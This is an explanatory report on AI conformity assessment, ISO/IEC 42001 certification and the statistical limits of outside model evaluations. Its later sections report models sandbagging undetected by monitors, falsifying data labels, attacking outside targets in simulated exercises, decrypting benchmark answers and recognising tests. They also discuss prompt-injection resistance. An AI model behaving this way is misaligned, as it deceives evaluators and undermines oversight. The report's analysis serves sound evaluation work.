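# Third-party certification and external audits of AI systems: what they can verify, and the proposals made in Japan

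## What certification, audit and evaluation mean

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. It includes certification, auditing, laboratory testing and inspection. Its vocabulary developed around manufactured goods, and governments, standards bodies and researchers now apply the same words to artificial intelligence. They propose to certify AI systems, to audit the companies that develop them, or to have outsiders evaluate a model before its release. These checks differ in who carries them out, what they examine and what kind of statement they produce.

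The common reference for these terms is ISO/IEC 17000, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. Its second edition, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, for instance in a regulation or a technical standard. It can be as exact as a voltage limit or as loose as an instruction to manage risk appropriately, and an assessment may find that it is not met. Because every assessment needs a stated requirement, anyone who wants a certificate that an AI system is safe first has to write down what the system must do to count as safe.

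### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the object being assessed. A company that checks its own product carries out a first-party assessment, even if it hires a consultant, provided it controls the consultant's work. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the object, for example a manufacturer inspecting its supplier or an auditor whom the manufacturer sends. Second parties also include consumer groups and regulators who enforce product law to protect the public.

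A third party is independent of the provider of the object being assessed and has no interest in that object as a user. Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. ISO/IEC define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. A firm that no developer controls is independent, but it may not be impartial if it hopes for more business next year from the developer it is assessing.

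Third-party checks cost more than self-checks and are not used for everything. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) considers third-party testing appropriate when, for example, the risks of non-compliance are high, the market demands it, or a supplier wants to give customers more confidence than its own word provides.

### From a test result to a certificate

An assessment has several steps, and much of the confusion about AI assurance comes from using the name of one step for another. The assessor first selects what to look at, since nobody can examine every unit or record, and then determines the facts by testing, inspection or audit. Someone reviews whether the evidence is adequate, and someone decides whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. If it does, the responsible body issues a statement, which ISO/IEC call attestation. The body may later repeat parts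 of the assessment at intervals to keep the statement valid, which is called surveillance.

Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. What AI researchers call an *evaluation* most closely resembles testing. The evaluator gives a model or system a set of tasks and measures what it can do or how it behaves, such as how many software flaws it finds or how often it refuses a dangerous request. *Conformity assessment*, a plain-language guide from ISO, gives the blood test as an example of testing. The laboratory provides a measurement, but deciding whether the patient is fit to fly also requires a criterion, which the laboratory does not have to provide. Likewise, an AI evaluation can be excellent without setting a pass mark.

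ISO/IEC define an *audit* as obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements, which must be set before the audit begins. In AI policy, "external audit" usually means an outside examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the developer supplies or gives access to. That evidence can include evaluation results, internal documents, interviews and security logs. Auditors' access varies widely, which is why a January 2026 proposal grades audits of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) by four AI Assurance Levels.

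*Certification* is attestation by a third party. A statement issued by the supplier itself is called a declaration. The CE mark on a toaster, for example, is based on the manufacturer's declaration that the product conforms to European Union law, and only some kinds of product require a designated outside body to take part. A certificate has a scope, and a reader who skips the scope can easily believe that the certificate covers more than it does. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw a certificate. ISO/IEC also warn that a statement of conformity does not in itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee.

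*Accreditation* is a third-party statement that a particular assessor (a certification body or laboratory) is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. People often use the word as a synonym for certification. Japanese uses 認証 (*ninshō*) for certification and 認定 (*nintei*) for accreditation, a distinction that is easy to lose in translation.

### The chain behind a certificate

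Suppose a car parts maker in Japan wants a certificate for its quality management. The relevant standard is ISO 9001, which contains requirements for how an organisation manages quality. ISO publishes the standard but tells prospective applicants that it does not certify anyone and that they need to find an external certification body.

An accreditation body then checks that the certification body is competent. AIセーフティ・インスティテュート's *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026), an activity report from a working group at Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), describes how this works in Japan. For ISO 9001, the Japan Accreditation Board (JAB) examines certification bodies against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and accredits those that meet it. For information security, a second organisation, ISMS-AC, also accredits certification bodies.

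The accredited certification body then audits the parts maker. It examines how the company identifies what customers require, manages its processes, sets quality targets, audits itself and involves top management in reviews. If the company meets ISO 9001, it gets the certificate. JAB checks the certification body periodically and when its accreditation is due for renewal, and foreign accreditation bodies examine JAB. This peer evaluation allows certificates to be recognized in other countries.

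ISO 9001 applies to the parts maker, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to the certification body that assesses it. ANSI's *ISO Management System vs Conformity Assessment Standards* makes the same distinction between standards for an organisation's own management and the "170xx" series for accreditation bodies, certification bodies and laboratories. JAB does not itself inspect the parts maker. Its accreditation gives a reason to trust the certification body's judgement that the parts maker meets ISO 9001, but adds no requirements to ISO 9001. If a standard omits something important, the gap remains even if every organisation applying it does its work perfectly.

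The chain also operates under a set of rules, called the *scheme*, that describes the objects to assess, identifies the requirements and provides the method. The *scheme owner* is the person or organisation that develops and maintains those rules. A government authority, a trade association or a certification body can be the owner, and the owner need not run the scheme from day to day.

### Organisations, products and people

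Certification usually has one of three objects. The parts maker with its ISO 9001 certificate is an example of an organisation.

The maker of a product such as a smart card can have the product's security functions assessed under the Common Criteria, an international framework based on the standard ISO/IEC 15408. In Japan, registered laboratories do the testing, and the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, is the certification body.

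Certification can apply to people. The Japanese register JRCA, for example, certifies individuals who audit management systems. It assesses their training, audit experience, specialist knowledge and continued learning.

None of these certificates can substitute for another. A factory can follow its quality procedures faithfully and still make a badly designed part. A skilled auditor can work for a badly run firm. AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), an interim report by two expert panels advising the Japanese government (the AI Strategy Council and its AI Institutional Study Group), similarly separates the assessment and certification of AI systems from that of the governance of organisations that use AI. The certificate now available under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is for organisations. Japan AISI's working group cautions that this certificate alone cannot show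 that an organisation governs its AI adequately.

### Four claims inside "this AI is safe"

The sentence "this AI is safe" sounds like a single statement. At least four different ones can stand behind it:

1. The developer follows a process. It assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and keeps records as a standard or its own policy requires.
2. The system passed stated tests. A particular version, on a particular date, met a particular mark.
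3. The system will not cause serious harm in use.
4. The developer's own safety statements are true. If the company has announced that it tested for some danger before release, it really did so, and the results were what it said they were.

None of these guarantees the others. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The company may hold monthly risk meetings, minute them properly, and still release a model that does badly on any serious test. The model may answer a thousand test questions correctly but give a wrong answer when a patient describes a symptom in a way that no test question did. Everything the company has published may be true, including a statement that it tested the model very little.

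The process claim fits the certification of organisations, and the test claim fits the testing and certification of products. The other two claims fit less neatly. ISO/IEC allow a claim to be the object of an assessment, and use two terms for confirming one. *Verification* confirms that a claim about past events or results already obtained is truthful. *Validation* confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An outsider with access to the records can therefore verify the claim "we ran these tests in March". "Our safeguards will stop misuse" is a prediction, so an assessor can at most find it plausible.

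The claim that a system will not cause serious harm is hard to verify because it concerns the future, including situations that nobody thought of when designing the tests. It is also too vague to check as it stands. Someone has to replace it with something more definite, such as a maximum failure rate, a list of outputs that the system must never produce, or conditions on where customers may use it. The assessor then checks the replacement. How well the replacement captures the original concern is a separate question, and probably the harder one.

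For each mechanism in the sections that follow, the thing to ask is which of these four claims it can support.

### Developer, provider and user

So far, "the developer" has meant whoever is responsible for an AI system. But several companies may share that responsibility, and Japanese policy documents give them separate names. The main definitions are in *AI事業者ガイドライン* (*AI Guidelines for Business*, 2026), a voluntary code from 総務省 and 経済産業省, the ministries responsible for communications and for industry.

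An *AI developer* is a business that develops AI systems. It collects data, trains and checks the model, and builds the system around it. Its role includes further training after the system is in use. An *AI provider* builds an AI system into an application, product or business process and supplies the result as a service. An *AI business user* is a business that uses an AI system or service in its own activities. One company can hold two or all three of these roles, and the ministries note that different departments of the same company may hold different roles.

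This list does not include consumers. The ministries call them "non-business users" and leave them outside the scope of the guidelines, although the guidelines set out what businesses should do for them. The two expert panels defined the user more broadly, as anyone who uses an AI service that someone else supplies, whether or not the use is for business.

The panels also mention a real service that shows the difference. Benesse, a Japanese education company, used another company's AI system to offer its customers an assistant for children's independent research projects. The other company is the developer and Benesse is the provider. A child who uses the assistant at home is a user in the panels' sense and a non-business user in the ministries'. If a cram school bought the service for its classes, the school would be an AI business user, and the service would involve all three roles under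 either definition.

総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a set of slides on the latest revision, lists a comment that the current division of roles may need review to see whether it still reflects reality, but the revised guidelines keep the three roles.

The division between developer, provider and user matters to an assessor because each holds different evidence about the system. The developer knows how it trained the model, the provider knows what it altered or connected, and the user sees what happens in daily work. The panels point out that a provider may train a system further before offering it, which changes what the system can do and may change the result of a risk assessment. They add that users cannot always find out how the developer dealt with risks. If Benesse had trained the research assistant further on its own teaching material, for example, the developer's test results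 would not cover the version the children used.

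## Certifying the organisation: AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work on AI. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares it with American and European rules, describes it as the first international standard of its kind. The "management system" in its title is the set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation directs its AI work. Organisations of any size can apply the standard if they provide or use products containing AI. The European standards body CEN adopted the text without changes in March 2026, but certification remains voluntary.

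An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate addresses the first of the four possible claims behind "this AI is safe", that the company follows a process. The company designs most of that process itself, before any auditor arrives.

### What the company decides first

A hypothetical firm of 60 people makes a program that sorts customer emails and sells it to online shops. The firm builds the program around a language model licensed from a large developer. One of the shops has asked the firm for a certificate.

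The firm has to decide what the certificate will cover. The standard (ISO, 2023) requires an organisation to determine its roles (provider, producer, customer and so on) and then set the boundaries of its management system. In *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, the American audit firm Sensiba tells clients they may include particular AI products, tools bought from others, or systems still in development. The email firm could put the whole company in scope or only the sorting program. Once it has chosen, "organization" in the standard refers only to the part inside the boundary, and "top management" means the people who run that part.

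Next, the firm writes criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and assesses its systems against them. It might accept a late reply about a refund but not a day's delay in reading a message about an overheating battery. The standard leaves the organisation to decide where that line falls. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* points out that the meaning of "unacceptable" has to come from context, contract or law. The firm also has to carry out an AI system impact assessment, which considers how its systems affect individuals, groups and society. ISO (2025) has a separate standard for these assessments, ISO/IEC 42005.

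The firm then chooses its controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. According to the compliance vendor RiskProfs, an annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, on subjects such as data, impact assessment and suppliers. The firm can omit some and add its own, but it has to justify its choices in a *statement of applicability*. Since it does not train models, it might omit a control on acquiring training data. It might add a daily human check of all messages that mention fire or injury. A few companies, including SAP, publish their statements. According to a note in the standard, a control may not have the effect the organisation assumed.

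Top management must also make someone responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard and reporting on its performance. Finally, the firm audits itself and its managers review the results.

### The audit and the three-year cycle

Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Readiness Guide* allows about four months for this preparation and puts stage 1 of the audit in the fifth. In stage 1, the certification body's auditors read the documents and check that the main pieces exist, such as the statement of applicability, the impact assessment and the internal audit.

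Stage 2 takes place in months six to eight. The auditors check whether the firm works as its documents describe by visiting, interviewing staff and sampling records. They might pick ten of the several hundred messages that mentioned fire or injury and trace each one through the logs to see whether somebody made the promised check.

If the firm fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. Certification bodies treat it as major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the firm must then correct it before getting a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan for correcting it is enough. The standard defines corrective action as removing the cause and preventing a recurrence. For example, if three of the ten checks are missing because the employee responsible was on holiday, the firm needs to appoint a deputy,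 because filling in the three forms afterwards would not prevent the same gap next time.

Reviewers who took no part in the audit read the report and decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. A firm certified in September 2026 can expect shorter audits by September 2027 and again in 2028, and needs a renewal audit before September 2029. The certification body can also carry out special audits in between and narrow the certificate's scope.

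A company may replace its model several times between audits. The auditors will check whether the company followed its own procedure for changes, which is different from testing each new model.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of the certification body

For the first year and a half, certification bodies had no common rules written for AI. They worked under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which does not specify what an auditor should know about machine learning or how long an AI audit should take.

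Certification began anyway. AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (Japan AISI) names the United States, South Korea, India, the Netherlands and Singapore among the countries that started early, and Microsoft and Google among the companies that obtained certificates. A careful certification body could set itself a higher standard than the general rules did, but a buyer comparing two early certificates could rely only on those rules. A three-year certificate from June 2025 could remain valid until June 2028 unless the certification body updates it sooner.

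ISO (2025) published the missing rules that July as ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1. The British standards body BSI says in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that specific competence criteria are needed because the market is new. The final draft, which ISO (2025) prepared early that year, details several of the requirements.

The first group concerns conflicts of interest. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, and the draft adds that calling such an audit an "inspection" or an "assessment" does not make it acceptable. The body may teach public courses that give only generic information, and may point out room for improvement during an audit as long as it does not recommend a particular solution.

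The draft requires the certification body to define what its people must know for each of three jobs, which are handling the application and choosing the team, auditing, and deciding on the certificate. This knowledge includes AI methods and the relevant law. The body must also match the team to the client's technical area, meaning the kind of AI (such as image recognition), its application (such as healthcare) or both. One person rarely knows all this, so the body may combine people into a competent group. An auditor with twenty years' experience of factory quality systems, for example, would need to learn a good deal about language models before assessing the email firm alone.

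Rules also require audit time to be calculated from the number of people who work on the AI life cycle, with adjustments for other factors. This makes sense for most companies, because more people produce more records, but it works less well where a small team handles a very capable model.

The certification body must have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, with cover proportionate to its clients' turnover. This insurance covers damage that results from failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, and a note specifies that it is not product liability insurance. Someone injured by a certified company's product should therefore not expect a payout from it merely because the company had a certificate.

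None of these rules changes what the client has to do to meet ISO/IEC 42001.

### Two companies with the same certificate

Suppose a second company of about the same size sells an AI agent that breaks into computer networks. Customers use it to find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals do. Like the email firm, the company wants a certificate for its only product.

The email firm allows no more than 1% of urgent messages to end up in the wrong queue, and the security company allows no more than 1% of attempts to turn the agent against somebody else's network to succeed. Each company runs a test, gets 0.8% and records the result. Its managers sign off on the remaining risk, and a named employee continues to monitor the figure. The auditors find the criteria, tests, signatures and monitoring in order, and both companies receive a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001.

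If each product met a thousand such cases in a year and performed as it did in the test, the email program would delay eight urgent messages and the agent would take part in eight break-ins, any of which could be at a hospital.

Both certificates are correct. Each confirms that the company identified its risks, set a criterion, applied it and kept records. The auditors could have objected if the security company had ignored the people whose networks the agent might attack, because the standard requires a company to consider the context in which its system operates. They could also have objected if the company had overlooked a legal limit, since its policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements. But the company did consider the people who might be attacked and decided that 0.8% was tolerable, and the standard contains no lower figure that the auditors could have required.

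*CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, also states that conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, adds that the standard has no technical classification of AI failures and no score for how exposed a particular system is. A buyer therefore cannot use the certificate to compare the two products, even in principle.

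The security company also chooses what the certificate covers, which makes the problem worse. It could have left out the agent and certified only the chatbot that answers customers' billing questions. That certificate would also be correct, and the company could mention it in the same brochure as the agent.

Something similar happened in South Korea under ISMS-P, a national certificate for information security and personal data protection. The telecoms company KT held a certificate that covered some of its IT services but not its telecommunications network. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, ordered KT to fix security weaknesses in that network and recommended extending the certificate to cover it.

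### Are certified organisations safer?

No published study appears to have measured whether organisations with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have fewer AI incidents or release safer systems. Existing research covers other benefits. *CORTEX* cites two studies, one from logistics and one from clinical settings, that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after companies implemented the standard, but customer trust can increase without a company's AI becoming less likely to harm customers.

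The best comparison is probably OHSAS 18001, an older management-system standard for health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it prescribes processes rather than results, but its results can be measured because authorities count injuries. Two large studies published in 2024 reached different conclusions.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 Danish workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, using data from 2010 to 2018. Two years before certification, the adopters already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents (rate ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.98). Three years after certification, the ratio was practically the same, at 0.85. Reportable accidents overall did not fall either. Either safer workplaces seek certification, or workplaces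 improve while preparing for it. The first explanation looks somewhat more likely if preparation takes months rather than years, because its effects would then probably not appear two years before certification.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, also found that safer workplaces were the ones seeking certification. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces, and compared changes in injuries and illnesses at certified workplaces with those at similar uncertified ones over the same period. By this method, certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers and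 also found better safety after certification, with larger gains where operations were more complex and more tightly linked.

The studies differ in country, method and the injuries they count, and they don't show which is right about cause. Both 2024 studies found that certified workplaces are safer on average, which is useful to a buyer choosing between suppliers. The finding is less useful to a government considering compulsory certification, because a certificate that every company must have no longer identifies the companies that were already careful.

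It is also unclear how much of this carries over to AI. Workplace injuries are common enough for a manager to see within a year whether a new procedure is working. The AI failures that people worry about most are rare, often affect people outside the company, and do not go into a national register.

For information security, where the standard is ISO/IEC 27001, the evidence is thinner. Mirtsch et al. (2021) asked 125 respondents why they had implemented it and what effects they had experienced, so the survey recorded opinions and did not count breaches. Breach counts do exist for South Korea's ISMS-P, whose design follows ISO/IEC 27001. Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reported in December 2025 that 27 of the 263 certified companies, about 10%, had suffered data breaches, and that none had ever lost its certificate. The 10% is hard to interpret without the rate for comparable uncertified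 companies, since companies that seek the certificate may well hold more personal data than most and attract more attacks.

Without any revocations, even after serious failures, certificate holders have little reason to keep up the work between audits. The government evidently saw this as a problem. Later that month, according to Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*, it announced that companies would lose the certificate for serious violations, such as leaking the data of more than 10 million people. A wider reform followed in April 2026, which the law firm Shin & Kim describes as aimed at the gap between compliance on paper and actual security.

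### What the certificate is good for

The Korean experience is the main argument against certificates of this kind. A company can write good procedures and produce the records that auditors ask for, but run its systems differently for the rest of the year. Auditors who sample ten records will catch a careless company more easily than one that prepares those records for the audit. Because the client also chooses the scope and the risk criterion, a company could hold a valid certificate without auditors ever examining the most dangerous thing it does.

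The argument in favour is that without a management system, often nobody in particular is responsible for the risks of a company's AI product, and if something goes wrong, nobody can reconstruct who knew what. ISO/IEC 42001 requires management to assign this responsibility, and the process creates records. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists the typical documents, which include risk assessments, impact assessments, records of staff competence, monitoring results and event logs. After a break-in, an investigator could learn from the security company's files who had accepted the 0.8% and on what evidence. An outside evaluator or auditor with access to those files would also have a much better starting point. This benefit remains even if the risk criterion is a poor one, as long as the product is in scope and the records are honest.

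There is also an economic argument for certification. 妹尾 (2025), *５ｔｈ Grand Canvas パネル*, a set of slides from a Japanese public research institute, starts from the premise that nobody can completely guarantee the quality of an AI system. Companies therefore need a shared idea of how much effort is enough, and the slides give the lack of a certification scheme as one reason companies hesitate to take risks with AI. A certificate could provide part of that shared idea, but it also risks reassuring people, including the security company's customers, about products that no auditor has tested.

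One proposed remedy is to certify the organisation and its systems together. EY, the accounting firm, and Microsoft suggested this for privacy management in a paper summarised by Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI). Auditors would still assess compliance with the standard's main text under the rules for certifying management systems, but would assess the controls in its annex under the rules for certifying products. The two companies want the same for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 already allows a product certification scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating the same checks. AISI observes that CE marking and Japan's own product standards scheme already cover both product and producer. It sees a harder problem in the fact that AI systems change far more often than the products for which those schemes were designed. ISO and IEC are working on ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for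 assessing AI systems themselves.

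## Testing the system: what an outside evaluation can show

An outside evaluator would rerun the test in which 0.8% of attempts to misuse the hypothetical security company's hacking agent succeeded, or design a harder one. The auditors who certified the company did not rerun the test.

An outside evaluation mainly supports one of the four claims behind "this AI is safe", the claim that the system passed stated tests. It can also help check a developer's own safety statements. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes evaluators rerunning a developer's tests, especially where the first result was surprising or close to a danger threshold. It is much harder to show from test results that the system will not cause serious harm in use.

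### How an evaluation works

Suppose the security company asks an evaluator to test its agent. The evaluator first has to choose a specific harm, because "cyber risk" is too broad to test. A customer might aim the agent at a network they don't own, or the agent might stray out of an authorised network by itself. These cases need different tests because only the first involves a human opponent. If the evaluator picks the first, they then have to decide whether to assume the customer is a teenager with an afternoon or a criminal group with a month.

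Evaluators next need to define failure, preferably before anyone has seen a result. For example, they need to decide whether a safeguard held if the agent refused to attack but explained where an attacker would start. Such decisions change scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a set of simple questions from Google researchers, counted a refusal to answer as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% on its main measure, and would have scored 67.4% if refusals had counted as correct.

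The evaluator then builds the tasks, in this case a set of practice networks. The customer has permission to attack some of them, so that an agent that refuses everything doesn't get full marks. The tasks also have to measure the right skill. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of hacking exercises, which may test skill at puzzles more than at real attacks. Publishing the tasks is risky because a model can learn the answers in training or find them online. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private.

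The test method depends on the question. To find out what a system *can* do, the evaluator tries to get its best performance by giving the model suitable tools, enough time and several attempts, which researchers call *elicitation*. Settings alone can make a large difference: Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on *Humanity's First Exam* at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at its highest. To find out whether safeguards hold, the evaluator attacks the system and changes approach after each refusal. Some safeguards are trained into the model and others surround it, such as a filter that blocks suspicious requests, so the evaluator has to record which ones were switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives results for attacks on the model without the finished product's extra filters.

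Scoring is easy when a program can check whether the agent reached a file it should not have. Free-form answers need human graders or another AI model, and both make mistakes. Kelly and colleagues used a Google model to grade answers and an Anthropic model to review those marked wrong. The Anthropic model flagged about 3% of these as possibly right.

Finally, the evaluator reports the result with the number of trials, the statistical uncertainty, the version and settings, and what nobody tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want findings to state the assumptions they depend on, partly because an update after the test can make the findings out of date. There is no agreed format for these reports. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the lack of technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

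Evaluators often have less information and time than this procedure suggests. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released in September, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from the developer, Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access through the model's programming interface. Apollo Research, another evaluator, had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days. Evaluators who can examine a model's weights or the developer's internal records have more evidence.

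### Why finding nothing proves less

In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. These results show that the model can do those tasks, however many others it fails.

METR could not use the same tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities because too few of them were hard enough. It still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 later in the year, it again thought full automation of AI research was unlikely and said it was uncertain.

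An evaluation can miss a dangerous ability that a model has. The evaluator may have chosen poor tools or given up too early, and a more patient evaluator may succeed later. Nobody may have thought to test for the ability. The model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to sandbag, could do so without alerting monitors designed to detect it.

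Positive results also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a case in which the model recognised a benchmark that measures how well models find obscure facts on the web, and decrypted its answers. The model's score was therefore not good evidence that it could find obscure facts, but the case did show that it could identify a test and decrypt the answers, which is arguably a more worrying ability.

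A positive test result is also weaker evidence of how a model will behave outside the test than of what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put GPT-6 Astra through simulated security exercises. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model could not reach any real system, and in its reasoning it often considered that the environment might be a simulation. UK AISI notes that if the model attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the target is fake, the result is notably weaker evidence about what it would do to a real one. The test shows that the model can plan such an attack, but not how willing it would be to do so outside the simulation.

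### What a clean run of tests allows

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* trials and the system fails none of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability equals 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the probability of seeing no failures would be below 5%.

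Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives a bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. A product that people use a million times a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't distinguish between the two. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and even then the product could fail once a day. Checking each trial by hand for a minute would take 50,000 hours, so testing on this scale is only practical when a program can score the results.

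Apollo Research ran an unusually large number of trials in which GPT-6 Astra labelled data for a simulated study of AI welfare. The model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. An evaluator with time for only 100 of those runs would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and the model falsified nothing. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate in those runs could still be as high as 0.015%, or one in about 6,700. This bound applies only to prompts that include the explanation, which most people who want data labelled would not think to write.

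The trials have to be independent, so repeating one question 3,000 times can't replace asking 3,000 different questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in groups of four close variants and put each variant to 18 models six times. In one group about spatial reasoning, the models got one variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts but made only 11 errors in 324 attempts on the other three combined. An evaluator who had written only those three would have formed a good impression of the models, and more repetitions would have strengthened it.

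The trials also have to represent real use. A test that is harder than real use overstates the failure rate. For example, OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Underestimating the failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it, and misuse makes underestimates hard to avoid.

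### When somebody is looking for the failure

The 3/*n* rule assumes that failures happen by chance, but a determined attacker uses each response to improve the next attempt. Once an approach works, they use it again and perhaps tell others.

If a weakness affects one request in 100,000, a test with 3,000 random requests would miss it 97% of the time, and the evaluator would then report an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But the failure rate may be close to 100% for an attacker who has found the right request.

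Attackers can also succeed by simply trying repeatedly. If each attempt to misuse the security company's agent had an independent 0.8% chance of success, a customer who made 100 attempts would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Much better safeguards only increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. By the same calculation, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 330 attempts.

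Measuring the effort an attack takes therefore makes more sense than measuring the share of attempts that succeed. In one of its tests, OpenAI lets automated attackers adjust their strategy as they go and reports the result by the number of attempts. If the attackers get 50 attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also keeps some attackers out of training to check that the model has not merely learned to resist the ones used in training.

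A useful report on the hacking agent might say that two experienced testers who knew the product well failed to misuse it in 80 hours. A buyer can compare the testers' skill, knowledge and time with those of the attackers they expect. But there is no formula like 3/*n* for extending the result to a more skilful attacker, or to the same two testers with next year's tools.

### Right once and right every time

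A model with a high score can still be quite unreliable, even when no one is attacking it. *Humanity's First Exam* asks easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best reached 92.4%.

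Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every try had to be right.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8% of the time, would have gotten all 16 answers right in only about 70% of the groups if its errors had been random. It did much better because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from answers that changed between runs. An evaluator needs more questions to find the consistent errors and more repetitions to find the intermittent ones.

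These figures are not everyday error rates, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model had got it wrong at least once. Of the wrong answers, 73% came from misreading pictures. Individual volunteers got about 91% of the original questions right.

None of the questions were about anything dangerous, but consistency matters just as much for a safety rule that an agent has to follow at every step of a long task. If the hacking agent has a 99.9% chance of staying inside the authorised network at each step, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of leaving at least once in 1,000 steps.

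### Tests that the model recognises

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as in actual use. That assumption is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at distinguishing tests from actual use.

Evaluators can measure this by reading the model's written reasoning and counting how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra, and in 50.6% when the model ran at maximum effort. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7%. In 2025, Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests.

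A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an example from UK AISI. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was in a test in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When UK AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. Anyone who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

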